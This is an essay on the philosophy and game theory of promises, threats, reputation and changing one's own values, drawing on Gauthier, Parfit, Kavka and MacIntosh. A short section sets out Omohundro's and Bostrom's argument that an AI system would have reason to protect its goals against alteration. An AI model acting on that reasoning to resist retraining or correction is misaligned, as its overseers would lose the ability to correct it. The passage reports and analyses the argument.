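In these models, new owners arrive at random and unseen, and some are better than the old ones. A person's values often don't change this way. If changes in her values can only weaken her commitments, a promisor who has defaulted can't regain trust, because nobody has reason to hope she has become more honest. A reputation survives more easily when values can drift in both directions.

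A visible change, such as a public conversion or the announced sale of a company, makes much of the old record irrelevant, so observers have to rely on what they think of the new values. This hurts an agent with a good reputation and helps one with a bad reputation. Deliberate revision and outside modification are worse still, because someone can choose when the values change. A borrower could repay small debts for years, then drop her scruples after someone lends her a large sum.

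What the reputation is for also matters. A firm known for one particular action has a problem if it stops wanting to take that action. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, studied a firm whose costs vary randomly from period to period and which announces each time what it intends to do. Customers see only the current announcement and whether the firm kept its word in the past. A patient firm can do about as well as if it could commit to the best action for each level of costs. Their proof requires that every action is sometimes impossible, and that the firm nearly always knows this before it announces. They mention Lincoln Electric, which promised its workers a share of its domestic profits in 1992, before losses abroad wiped out those profits.

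Tastes can vary much as costs do. A promisor who comes to hate farm work can promise money next time and still have a perfect record, as long as she remains disposed to keep her word. But she must still keep the promises she made before her tastes changed, and she will do so for the sake of her reputation only if it is worth more to her than what she would gain by breaking them.

### Last periods and single dealings

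With δ = 0.9, the promisor's future dealings are worth 45 to her, so she would not give them up to escape a debt of 40. A hazard of 0.1 lowers their value to about 21, and she would then default. A reputation built on repaying small debts may therefore give no assurance that she will repay a large one.

In the last period she has no future dealings to protect, and if everyone knows that she is selfish, backward induction implies that her promises aren't credible in any earlier period either. Uncertainty about her type delays this breakdown, as it did for the first eleven entrants, but doesn't prevent it. An expected change of values can have the same effect as a last period. A trader who plans to enter a monastery next month, and doesn't care what people will think of him once he is there, has no more reason to pay his suppliers than one who is about to retire.

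Each customer in the models above buys only once, but the purchase can still affect the promisor's reputation because later customers learn what happened. They also need to understand what they learn. In *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, Deb and Ishii (2025) constructed examples in which observers are unsure how the signs they see relate to the agent's conduct. In these examples, a patient agent does much worse than she would if she could commit.

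The notes *Kreps (1990)* (2010) summarise Kreps's ingenious answer to the problem of last periods. A seller buys a trading name and can sell it again for the same price if he hasn't abused it, so the name works like a bond. In the trust game, a promisor about to retire would repay if her name would sell for more than 5, even if she had lost all interest in the business. But a buyer will pay for the name only if he expects customers of his own. Someone who privately promises a dying friend to look after his papers has no name to sell and no reputation at stake.

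## Whether it can be rational to carry out a promise or threat at a loss

Some people who make promises have no bond to lose, no reputation they could sell and nobody to deal with afterwards. *Assure and Threaten*, by the philosopher David Gauthier (1994), adapts a story of David Hume's about such a person. Two farmers would each do better if they helped each other harvest. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later, so she would have to help first. He would gladly help her later if he had to do so to get her help now. But after the harvest he is selling his farm and retiring to Florida, and he doesn't care how she fares. When her turn comes, helping her will only make him worse off.

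On the standard view of practical rationality, an act is rational only if, at the time of acting, it serves the agent's aims at least as well as anything else he could do. So the farmer should not help. His neighbour can see this, so both harvest alone, as backward induction predicts in the trust game.

Philosophers extend the argument to intentions. Suppose the farmer is a poor liar, so only a sincere promise will persuade her. To promise sincerely, he must intend to help. But he knows that he will have sufficient reason not to help and that he acts on his reasons, so he can't form that intention. Because he is rational, he can't make the promise that would best serve his aims.

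A good liar wouldn't have this problem. Suppose first players in the trust game see through an insincere promise with probability *d* and always believe a sincere one. A sincere promisor gets 5 and an insincere one gets 10(1 − *d*) on average, so sincerity does better only if *d* is above one half. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, says it would be better still to seem trustworthy while remaining self-interested. Gauthier's reply, in his earlier work, was that people are too translucent to do this reliably, and most of the dispute takes that for granted.

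### Gauthier's two tests

Gauthier thought that the standard view of rationality must be wrong if acting rationally, as it defines this, makes an agent's life go worse by her own lights. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he recommended "constrained maximization". A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people disposed to do the same, even when she could gain by breaking one, and otherwise does whatever serves her aims best. Gauthier argued that a self-interested person would choose this disposition because others will exclude her from agreements if she lacks it. He inferred that the acts it leads to are also rational. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, called this step the Inheritance Principle, which says that if a rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are her choices.

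In a 1984 article on nuclear deterrence, Gauthier had already applied the idea to single intentions. On that theory, an act is rational if forming the intention to do it was best for the agent's aims. The promisor in the trust game gets 5 if she sincerely promises and repays, and 0 if she never promises, so it is rational for her to repay. If the incumbent's threat of a price war keeps entrants out nine times in ten, making the threat has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.9. An incumbent that makes no threat faces entry, accommodates and gets 4. Making the threat is therefore better, so on this theory it is rational to fight when an entrant comes in anyway. The same is true of any threat in this game that works more than five times in eleven.

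By 1994 Gauthier had changed the test. He wanted a rule that would release people from foolish promises. Suppose a man promises to meet a friend tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If the friend would hardly mind, the man should break his promise. But the rule can't release people from every promise that was less than ideal. A buyer who offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 could then take the goods and refuse to pay, and sellers who knew this would not deal with him. Gauthier's solution was that carrying out a commitment at a loss is rational only if it still leaves the agent better off than if she had never made one. The buyer must pay, provided the goods are worth more than $100 to him, and the man with the interview may break his promise.

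| | Standard view | 1984 theory | 1994 theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying after being helped | Irrational: 5 against 10 | Rational: 5 against 0 | Rational: 5 against 0 |
| Fighting after a failed threat | Irrational: −1 against 4 | Rational: 8.9 against 4 | Irrational: −1 against 4 |

The incumbent that fights ends with −1, when it could have had 4 by never threatening. A rational agent can't intend to do something it knows it will have no good reason to do, so it can't sincerely make the threat either.

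The 1994 test also rules out some promises, as Gauthier showed with another version of the harvest story. Suppose the arrangement is worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, and that harvesting alone is worth 5. Promising to help is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to promise. But if he is unlucky, helping will leave him with 0 when he could have had 5, so by the test he should not help. His neighbour gets 9 if she does not help him, and 10 if she does and he always helps in return. If he will help only when he is lucky, she can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she refuses, and he loses a deal that would have suited them both.

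### The deterrence paradox

Gauthier's two theories differ most over a problem about nuclear weapons that Kavka (1978) posed in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. A nation believes that only the threat of retaliation will prevent a nuclear attack, and that a sincere threat will very probably work. Bluffing is too risky, because spies or leaks might expose it. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

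Kavka drew three conclusions. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. A rational and morally good agent can't form it, though, because she sees conclusive reasons against the act. So if she is to do the right thing, she may first have to corrupt herself, for example by going through some programme of re-education that leaves her vengeful. Schelling's bargainers could hand a decision to a delegate, and Kavka suggests that someone with no suitable delegate might have to turn her own future self into one. He conceded that few real situations fit his description, since bluffing is usually a promising option. (In his later toxin puzzle, the prize is for merely intending to drink a mild poison.)

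*Devil's bargains and the real world* (David Lewis, 1984) points out that Kavka's paradox about morality has a parallel about rationality. Forming the intention to retaliate may serve the nation's ends even though retaliating would not. Gauthier answered in 1984 that if the intention is rational, then so is retaliating, because anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts, and one can judge the first right and the second wrong. He thought such cases were sad because the right act may cause the wrong one.

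Gauthier later gave up his defence of retaliation, but for a different reason. When a promisor has to act, she has already got the help she wanted, and nothing suggests that promising was a mistake. A threatener has to act only if her threat has failed. Even if she judged the odds of failure correctly, she now knows that she would have done better not to make the threat, and Gauthier came to think that a rational agent can't ignore this.

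MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes the difference this way: a promisor who repays can console herself that she is still ahead, while a threatener who retaliates can't. But he doubts that this settles the matter. By Gauthier's own standard, agents should deliberate in the way that makes their lives go best, and an incumbent that can't threaten gives up an expected 8.9 for a certain 4. In the nuclear case, the 1994 theory protects the nation from an unlikely disaster by exposing it to a likely one. MacIntosh finds it hard to say which theory is more intuitive. That seems right to me only for threats. An ordinary promise passes both tests, so the argument for keeping it doesn't depend on which theory is more intuitive.

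Gauthier did readmit some threats, as parts of a policy. Suppose the incumbent faces ten entrants in separate markets, threatens all of them, and has to fight one. It earns 10 in each of the other nine markets and loses 1 in the fight, ending with 89, against 40 if it had never adopted a policy of threatening, so it is rational to fight. The theory still excludes an "apocalyptic" threat, where a single failure would lose more than the whole policy could gain. If a fight would cost the incumbent 1,000 and the threat fails once in a thousand times, each threat has an expected value of 8.99, slightly more than the ordinary one. But a single failure among the ten would leave the incumbent at −910. Nuclear retaliation is the obvious example, so Gauthier ended up close to Kavka's view that a rational nation may be unable to make the threat that would protect it.

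### Bombs, coconuts and a robber

Parfit's objection applies to promises as well as threats. He agrees that it can be in someone's interests to have a disposition, and rational for her to acquire it, but he denies that this makes it rational to act on that disposition. His article, which he completed in 1994, deals with Gauthier's earlier theory and its revisions, and does not discuss *Assure and Threaten*.

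In his first case, two people who can read each other's intentions live on a desert island. One makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This precaution is sensible, but the second man is unlucky, because the first man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

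Gauthier's original view, which Parfit labels (A), was that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. The islander acquired his disposition in that belief, so on (A) it is rational for him to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion but later retreated to (B), on which the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Because the disposition is about to kill the islander, he no longer has reason to believe this, so he can rationally hand over the coconut.

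Parfit then changed the story so that the disposition had saved the islander's life some years earlier. Acquiring it made his life go better, even if it kills him today, so under (B) he should die after all. In this version, a rescue party has also just landed, so he would soon be free if he gave in. Parfit saw no reason to stay loyal to a disposition merely because it was once useful.

That leaves (C), on which it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it *now* is making one's life go better. (C) implies that it is rational for the islander to hand over the coconut, but it does not support keeping the promises that Gauthier most wanted to defend. In the trust game, once the first player has helped, being trustworthy no longer benefits the promisor if she can break her word secretly or has no future dealings to protect. (C) then implies that she should keep the money, even if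 she can no longer lose her disposition to be trustworthy. Parfit replies that a strong disposition may excuse an act without making it rational, and Gauthier would have to say the same of an islander who could not bring himself to hand over the coconut.

Parfit took his second case from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threatening him is pointless. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. Gauthier answered that these acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is beyond threats. So Parfit supposed that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does. The crazy acts now only do harm, yet on Gauthier's view they are still rational because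 they come from a disposition that is advantageous to have. Parfit found this very hard to believe, and the case is a serious problem for any theory that counts acts as rational because rational dispositions cause them.

### Gauthier's best reply

*Assure and Threaten* contains a better answer to the robber case than the one Gauthier gave. In that article, an agent is bound by having done something she could not have done while intending to act otherwise. A promisor can't sincerely promise to repay while intending to keep the money, whereas the father could have taken the drug while intending to leave his manuscripts alone. Burning them is a side effect of what he chose, so the 1994 theory doesn't count it as rational. Parfit says that keeping a promise is also an unwelcome side effect, in this case of being trustworthy. That is less convincing, because the promisor had to decide to repay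 to be able to promise at all.

The coconut case is harder to deal with. If the islander has a policy of ignoring threats and would have died years ago without it, he is better off for having adopted it, even counting his death today. The 1994 theory therefore seems to imply that he should refuse, just as (B) did.

Gauthier also gave a more general reply to Parfit, whose position resembles the point that a belief can be useful without being true. He denied that there is a standard each act must meet on its own, as truth is for beliefs. A way of deliberating serves an agent's aims both through the acts it recommends and through the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere promise. A promisor who deliberates in Gauthier's way gets 5, and one who deliberates in the standard way gets 0. A defender of the standard view has to advise the second promisor to convince herself that repaying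 is rational, which is false on that view. Gauthier granted that this advice is consistent, but he saw no reason to accept a theory that makes rational deliberation defeat itself when another theory does not.

Parfit was not troubled by self-defeat of this kind. If a demon rewarded people for reasoning badly, their reasoning would still be bad, and he thought practical irrationality could be rewarded in the same way. Darwall's diagnosis explains why neither Parfit nor Gauthier could persuade the other. Parfit starts from an aim and uses it to judge acts and dispositions separately, so he has no reason to expect the two judgments to agree. Gauthier starts from what an ideally rational person would be disposed to choose, and takes that as evidence of which acts are rational. Darwall also saw a tension in Gauthier's position, because Gauthier uses the agent's aims to justify the disposition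 when he could just as well use them to judge the act directly.

Philosophers still disagree, and not all of them accept the assumption that Gauthier and Kavka share about intentions. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon 1996) defends the view that a fully rational agent can intend to retaliate while knowing that retaliation would be irrational. Much of this disagreement matters less than it might seem to someone deciding whether to rely on a promise. Parfit agrees that the promisor should become trustworthy if she can, and a trustworthy promisor repays whether or not philosophers consider it rational. A theory of rationality affects her credibility mainly if she believes it. Parfit allows that people may find it harder to become disposed to do what they think is irrational, and that they may need drugs or hypnosis where someone with Gauthier's beliefs could simply decide.

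### If her values change before she has to act

Gauthier set changes of values aside in *Assure and Threaten*, but his tests can be applied to them. Suppose the promisor receives help worth 10 to her and owes a week of farm work in return, a burden of 5. By the time the work is due, she has come to hate it. Under the 1994 test, applied to her new values, she should still do the work as long as the burden is less than 10. If it is now 11, repaying would leave her worse off than if she had never promised, so the test no longer requires it. This promise can therefore still bind her after her values have changed a good deal, but only up to a limit.

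The 1984 test looks sturdier because it depends on whether the intention was best when the agent formed it, which later events cannot change. But Gauthier allowed an agent to drop a commitment if her circumstances turned out quite different from those she had envisaged, and a change in her values might count. As Kroon reads the 1984 article, it also appealed to the agent's integrity over time, arguing that she cannot be acting irrationally if she just follows through on a rational intention and nothing in her has changed. That argument has little force once she has changed. Neither test can bind an agent who no longer uses it to deliberate, so anyone able to retrain or indoctrinate her could remove the rule along with the values.

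How easily she could lose the rule depends on what kind of thing it is, and MacIntosh (1989) argued in *Two Gauthiers?* that Gauthier never made this clear. The constrained maximizer's disposition might be a mechanism, such as a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes her repay regardless of what she wants at the time. It would then work like Schelling's removal of options, but her repaying would hardly be a free and rational choice. Or the disposition might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share it. She would then repay because she wants to, and so no longer at a loss. MacIntosh favours the second reading, which leaves open why she would keep the new preference after the first player has helped her.

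## Changing one's own values in order to be believed

In 1987 the economist Robert Frank asked whether a self-interested person who could choose his own preferences would choose to have a conscience. He argued that such a person might well do so, as long as others could tell, at least roughly, who had one. A conscience costs its owner money whenever it stops him from cheating, but people will trust him with opportunities they would never give someone without one.

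### When a distorted preference pays

The same kind of gain occurs in ordinary competition. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If both owners care only about profit, each does best by selling half the difference between 12 and the other's sales. Each then sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16.

Now suppose one owner comes to enjoy selling for its own sake, so that each unit is worth 3 more to her than the money it brings in. Her rival can see this and expects her to sell a lot whatever he does, so he cuts back. She sells 6, he sells 3, and the price falls to 3. Not counting her enjoyment, she earns 18 and he earns 9. She could get the same result by hiring a manager on a bonus of 3 per unit and lowering the manager's salary by what she expects the bonus to cost.

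If her rival can't see that she has changed, he goes on selling 4. Her new taste then leads her to sell 5.5, the price drops to 2.5, and she earns only 13.75. She benefits from the taste only if it changes how much he sells.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that the result in this example holds much more generally. They considered games in which players can vary their actions by small amounts, and any way of distorting a player's preferences, such as altruism, spite or overconfidence. In almost every such game, and for almost every kind of distortion, a player gets a higher real payoff with some degree of the distortion than with none, provided that the other players can see it.

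Let *a* be the degree of the distortion, *x* and *y* the equilibrium actions of the player and her opponent, and π her real payoff. A slight distortion changes her payoff at the rate

dπ/d*a* = (∂π/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*a*) + (∂π/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*a*).

The first product is the effect of the change in her own action. It is zero when *a* is zero, because an undistorted player already chooses the best *x*, and a small step away from it barely lowers her payoff. The other product is the effect of her opponent's response, and it is zero only by coincidence. In the duopoly, a taste worth 0.3 per unit would lead the owner to sell 4.2. If her rival kept selling 4, she would lose 0.04. But he cuts back to 3.9, which raises the price by 0.1 on every unit she sells and brings her 0.42.

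Heifetz and colleagues were mainly interested in evolution. If people with higher real payoffs have more children or more imitators, their theorem implies that the population will not end up consisting only of people who maximise their payoffs. It doesn't imply that the population will consist of people with a conscience, because the distortion that raises real payoffs can be positive or negative. In the duopoly, a little spite towards the rival would help the owner, while a little goodwill would hurt her. The theorem also doesn't cover the trust game, where the promisor has only two options. She would still keep the money if her distaste for cheating were worth less than 5, so a conscience doesn't help her there unless it is fairly strong.

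All this depends on others being able to observe an agent's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues note that several economists, including Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, have shown that evolution favours plain payoff maximisers when nobody can observe preferences. Dekel and his co-authors also found that when preferences are visible, payoff maximisers cannot last in symmetric games where they would end up with less than they could all get by acting alike.

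Between these extremes, the duopoly example suggests that a modest distortion can be profitable even when the rival rarely sees it, but the gain is small. Suppose the rival sees the owner's taste with probability *p* and otherwise takes her for an ordinary owner, and she knows whether he has seen it. A taste worth 3 per unit then raises her expected profit only if *p* is above 0.53. If *p* is 0.1, the best taste for her is worth about 0.27 per unit and raises her expected profit by about 0.02.

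### The reversion problem

The owner gains because her rival decides to sell only 3. Once he can't change that decision, an owner who cared only about profit would sell 4.5 and earn 20.25. So it seems that she should acquire the taste, wait until his decision is fixed, and then get rid of the taste.

| | She sells | He sells | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares only about profit | 4 | 4 | 16 |
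| She visibly enjoys selling | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| She enjoys selling, but he can't see it | 5.5 | 4 | 13.75 |
| She visibly enjoys selling, then stops once he has settled | 4.5 | 3 | 20.25 |

Her rival can work this out too. If he expects her to lose the taste in time, he will sell 4, and she will be back at 16. This is the reversion problem. An agent who can adopt a disposition for its benefits seems able, and rationally required, to drop it after receiving them.

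MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, argued that the problem defeats Gauthier's defence of promise-keeping on Gauthier's own terms. Before the first player decides, the promisor benefits from being disposed to repay, and by Gauthier's original principle that makes repaying rational. After he has helped, the disposition's only remaining effect is to make her hand over 5, so she now benefits from being disposed to keep the money. She had reason to adopt each disposition at some point, and MacIntosh thought that the more recent one should decide. The change is in what the disposition to repay can still do for her, since she always knew that this moment would come and has learned nothing new.

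He tried several repairs on Gauthier's behalf. One is that she should have whichever disposition benefits her most overall, but once she has received help, only what is still to come counts. Another is that she should make the disposition irrevocable. She will then repay, but only because she can't do otherwise, and under Gauthier's principle she should still change her disposition if she could.

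MacIntosh later extended the argument to Gauthier's 1994 test. Once the first player has helped, the second player's intention to keep the money also passes the test, since forming that intention and acting on it brings her 10 instead of 5. Gauthier replied, in correspondence, that a promisor who would revert does not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agreed, but thought this showed that she needs a different way of deliberating from the one Gauthier described. On Gauthier's account, she keeps her original desires and continues to use them to decide which intentions are worth having, so she has no reason to stay as she was when she promised.

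The argument assumes that she will reopen the question after she gets the help. It might not apply to a promisor with a firm policy of not reconsidering. But as long as her old desires are intact, MacIntosh can ask why she should stick to the policy when dropping it would better satisfy those desires.

### Replacing the aim

MacIntosh's own solution is for the promisor to change what she wants. On his theory, it is rational to keep one's preferences unless having different ones would do more to achieve the aims of the present ones. The selfish promisor would end up with more money if she visibly came to care more about repaying people who relied on her word than about money, so her desire for money gives her a reason to change. When repayment is due, she repays because that is what she then wants most, and she never acts against the desires she has at the time.

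MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, separated the reason for acquiring a preference from what the preference is for. On this distinction, a promisor can adopt a value as a tool and still keep it after it has served its purpose. For example, a man might take up chess to meet people in a new town. If he plays only for the company, he will stop when he has enough friends, but if he has come to love chess, he will go on playing. Similarly, the promisor has to care about repaying for its own sake, even though she acquired that value in order to be believed.

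In the duopoly, if the owner lost her taste for selling once her rival had settled, her payoff by her old values would rise from 18 to 20.25. By her new values, each unit she sells is worth an extra 3, so selling 6 units is worth 18 + 18 = 36 to her, and selling 4.5 is worth 20.25 + 13.5 = 33.75. By those values, losing the taste would leave her 2.25 worse off.

MacIntosh worked out which new preferences would lead two players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Ranking joint cooperation above every other outcome isn't enough. Suppose each player now values joint cooperation at 40, defecting against a cooperator at 30, joint defection at 20 and cooperating with a defector at 10. If they choose in secret, and each thinks the other equally likely to cooperate or defect,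 both choices are worth 25. For cooperation to be the better choice, they must care about the act of cooperating with someone who shares their new preferences, and not just about the result. The promisor in the trust game can manage with a simpler preference, because she sees whether the first player has helped before she has to act.

MacIntosh also recommends changing one's values only as much as is needed to be believed. The promisor need not come to enjoy giving money away, and an agent who wants to deter an attack can go on hating harm except in retaliation. But values changed this little can be rather ungenerous. His cooperators still want to exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally, and they want to honour a commitment only if it could have influenced the person they made it to. So a promisor with such values could keep the money if she learned that the first player would have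 helped her anyway. People who adopt values purely for the advantages have no reason to adopt ones that protect generous people.

### The pill test

Suppose that after the first player has helped, someone offers the promisor a free pill that will remove whatever now makes her want to repay. Whether she takes it depends on why she wants to repay. Imagine two promisors, Ann and Beth. Ann cares only about money and her own comfort, but breaking her word would make her feel guilty, which for her would be as bad as losing 6. Beth wouldn't feel especially guilty, but she cares about keeping the promise itself, and to her breaking it would be as bad as losing 6.

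Without the pill, both Ann and Beth repay, because keeping the money is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to each of them and repaying is worth 5. If the pill is available, Ann takes it and keeps the money, since she can then have the 10 without guilt. Beth judges the pill by what she cares about now. If she took it, she would end up with 10 and a broken promise, which she values at 4, so she refuses the pill and repays.

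The fact that Beth wouldn't mind about the promise after taking the pill gives her no reason to take it. Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, made a similar point about life insurance. A man buys it because he wants his family to have enough money after his death, although he won't be there to enjoy the result. Macintosh concluded that a rational agent tries to bring about what she wants, whether or not she will still want it when it happens. If Beth cared only about being satisfied with how things turned out, she would take the pill as readily as Ann.

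People have ordinary substitutes for the pill. Ann could have a few drinks, avoid the street where the first player lives, or spend her evenings with friends who tell her that he can afford the loss. Guilt is a penalty like any other, and she will keep her word because of it only if getting rid of it would cost her more than 5. Akdeniz and van Veelen mentioned a preference for repaying alongside bad feelings about not repaying, but the pill shows that these are separate sources of commitment and that the preference is more reliable. It also shows why the first player may not learn enough from a good record. Ann and Beth have both always repaid, so he would learn more by watching what each does when she has a chance to stop caring.

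### Why an agent would protect its new values

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012, made a similar but more general argument that an AI system with almost any goals would have reason to protect them. The system would judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. A later version with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones, so the change would count as a loss. Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that an arsonist alters so that it enjoys burning books. The agent has good reason to resist the alteration, even though it would be content afterwards.

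Bostrom and Omohundro both allowed that an agent may have reason to change its goals in cases like the selfish promisor's. Otherwise she would have to protect her selfishness too, and nobody would ever help her. Bostrom pointed out that an agent might miss out on good deals because its partners could not trust it. It could then make honouring its commitments one of its final goals and let its partners verify the change. Omohundro mentioned adding a taste for revenge to deter attackers. Bostrom's other exceptions include agents with goals about their own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate, and goals that matter so rarely that they are not worth storing. He added that other parties may care what an agent's goals are, which can give it a reason to change them.

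In all these cases the change serves the agent's present goals, as MacIntosh's theory requires. MacIntosh also held that keeping one's preferences usually serves one's goals, because people who want something tend to bring it about. The same principle can therefore give a promisor reason to replace her old values and then, once she has the new ones, to protect them.

This gives an agent a reason to guard its values, but the agent may still fail. It might not notice a gradual change, and a person with muddled values may not have a clear standard for judging such a change.

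### Revision, drift and interference

If a promisor who can change her values at will is still selfish underneath, the hazard *h* just after the first player helps is close to 1. But if she is like Beth, she would change back only if she wanted to, and she doesn't. The first player then needs to worry only about changes she doesn't control, which might put *h* at 0.1. She may even lower it further, since she now has a reason to avoid Ann's friends. Deliberate revision doesn't threaten a commitment as long as the agent's current values govern the revision and favour the commitment.

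Beth's values can drift without her approval. Over several years, she might get bored with farm work and farmers and stop caring about the promise. Outside modification can go directly against her current values, as when a relative who hopes to inherit the money slips the pill into her tea. Beforehand, she would regard either change as a loss, but she may be unable to prevent it.

Macintosh drew a similar distinction in response to a different problem. If a person *is* her present cares, she cannot serve them by giving them up, because she would no longer exist afterwards. He replied that persons by nature revise themselves through reasoning. In his example, an evil empire will attack Christ's people unless Christ would retaliate if it did. If Christ sees that valuing revenge will prevent all the harm, and comes to value it for that reason, he is still Christ, even though his values now resemble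 Dr Strangelove's. He would no longer be Christ if someone had wiped his brain and conditioned those values into it.

That is a bold theory of personal identity, and the first player doesn't need it. If he knows the promisor's values, he can predict what she will do to them, and that is enough for him. He can predict much less about what time or other people will do to them.

### Whether anyone can choose what to value

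Most people can't start caring about something just because doing so would benefit them. MacIntosh thinks that a fully rational agent could, and that her values would shift as automatically as her beliefs do when she gets new evidence. The comparison is awkward for him because he accepts that it would be irrational to believe something for money, which is no evidence that it is true. Similarly, the money Beth stands to gain by caring about promises doesn't seem to show that promises are worth caring about. He answers that beliefs have to meet a standard of truth, and that no similar standard applies to the things people want for their own sake. Anyone who thinks that some things really are more worth wanting than others will find this unconvincing.

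But his solution can work without such automatic changes. An agent who can't change her values directly may be able to arrange the change through hypnosis, conditioning or, as Macintosh put it, "hanging out with the wrong or the right people". She then has to take the burden of the process into account, and in the trust game the change is worthwhile if that burden is less than 5. A slow method is better for the first player than a quick one. A woman who spent two years in a religious community learning to care about keeping her word can't unlearn that in an afternoon, and her neighbours know that she went.

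MacIntosh suggests that most people have been through something like this. Small children are bad at hiding what they want, and their parents won't trust them with treats meant for everyone until they seem to want to share. A selfish child therefore has a selfish reason to become fair. This plausibly describes the pressure on children, but the parents cause much of the change, so it fits outside modification at least as well as deliberate revision. Where a value came from may not matter much to someone relying on it later, who needs to know whether the person holding it would now defend it.

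### Bad faith

Another objection is that an agent who replaces her aims for gain betrays them. Someone who hates harm, and makes herself want revenge to prevent it, seems to have abandoned what she stood for. MacIntosh answered that no aim can require permanent loyalty. Suppose a moral theory requires an agent always to do what best advances some good, and never to become willing to act against it. One can then invent a case, such as nuclear deterrence, in which she can best advance the good only by becoming willing to act against it. The theory then requires her both to change herself and not to, so he concludes that it is false. On his own view, she acts in good faith throughout because she is always faithful to the aim she has at the time.

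This does not prove MacIntosh's conclusion that a retaliator with new values does nothing wrong. His opponents can avoid the contradiction by judging the two acts separately, as Lewis did, allowing her to change herself but still condemning what she does afterward. The objection has much less force against promises, since a person who used to care only about money betrays little of value by coming to care about keeping her word.

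### Pressure to change again

On MacIntosh's theory, Beth should give up her new values too if doing so would serve them better, which should worry anyone who relies on her. Suppose she owes money to ten people and cares equally about repaying each of them. Someone with a grudge against one creditor threatens to ruin her, so that she can repay nobody, unless she stops caring about repaying that creditor. By her own values nine repayments are better than none, so this time she takes the pill. The creditor was right about what she valued, but he also needed to know who could put pressure on her.

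She could protect him by caring, above all else, that her values stay as they are. MacIntosh agrees that an agent with that preference would have no reason to revise her other values, but she would also be unable to change for the next person who needed a new assurance from her. MacIntosh also doubts that any aim is completely safe. He imagines a demon who will make an agent violate her aim immediately unless she becomes willing to violate it later, in some unlikely event. Her aim itself then gives her a reason to become willing. An agent might also adopt values that make threatening her pointless, but she would have to do so before the threat was made.

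Other people can exploit this flexibility with offers as well as threats. In one of Macintosh's examples, a man with many marbles is tired of defending them from a rival who wants as many as he can get. The owner offers the rival five marbles if he will come to want exactly five. Both benefit, since the rival gets some marbles and the owner no longer has to defend the rest. But the owner could instead offer five on condition that the rival comes to hate marbles. Macintosh thinks the rival should accept even then, because he will get more of what he wants now, although he will wish he had none as soon as they arrive. This follows from the theory, but it makes an agent who can change her values at will look easy to exploit.

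When several agents can all change their values to be believed, they may harm each other. The philosopher Peter Danielson worried that each would inflate her preferences so that others had to offer more for her cooperation. MacIntosh replied that the players in his prisoner's dilemma have an interest in coordinating their preferences, not in outdoing each other. That is true of his example but not of the duopoly. If both owners can visibly acquire a taste for selling, each one's best response to the other is a taste worth 2.4 per unit. They then sell 4.8 units each, the price falls to 2.4, and each earns 11.52 instead of the 16 they would earn if both cared only about profit. An owner who went back to caring only about profit while her rival kept his taste would earn even less, 10.24.

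## Resolutions: binding one's own later self

A person who wants to get out of a promise has to ask whoever she made it to, but a person who wants to get out of a resolution needs only her own permission. A smoker who has resolved to quit is most likely to seek that permission at the moments when she is also most likely to give it. Hobbes raised this difficulty in Part II of *Leviathan* (1651), when he argued that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws. He held that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound", and reasoned that a sovereign who can repeal a law whenever it troubles him was free of it even before he repealed it.

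### Whether one can release oneself

The philosopher Marcus Singer revived the argument in 1959. He argued that if one person owes something to another, the other has a right to it, and anyone who has a right can give it up. But nobody can release himself from an obligation, so nobody can owe himself anything. According to Singer, someone who says "I promise myself" is only expressing determination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* reviews the replies.

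Followers of Kant reply that people can't waive some duties to themselves, such as self-respect, because these don't arise from any agreement. This hardly explains how a resolution to learn Greek could bind someone, since nobody has a duty to learn Greek before resolving to. Paul Schofield argues that a young smoker owes it to his older self to stop, and can't waive the duty now because he doesn't yet occupy the older man's point of view. But then he ought to stop whether or not he has resolved to, so his resolution adds nothing to his duty.

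Others accept that people can release themselves but hold that they are bound until they do. G. A. Cohen pointed out that a legislator who is subject to his own law is bound by it until he repeals it. Connie Rosati says the same of promises to oneself, comparing them to a promise made to a friend, who could release the promisor at any time but may not have done so yet. Schofield objects that if merely deciding to smoke repeals the rule against smoking, the rule can never restrain anyone.

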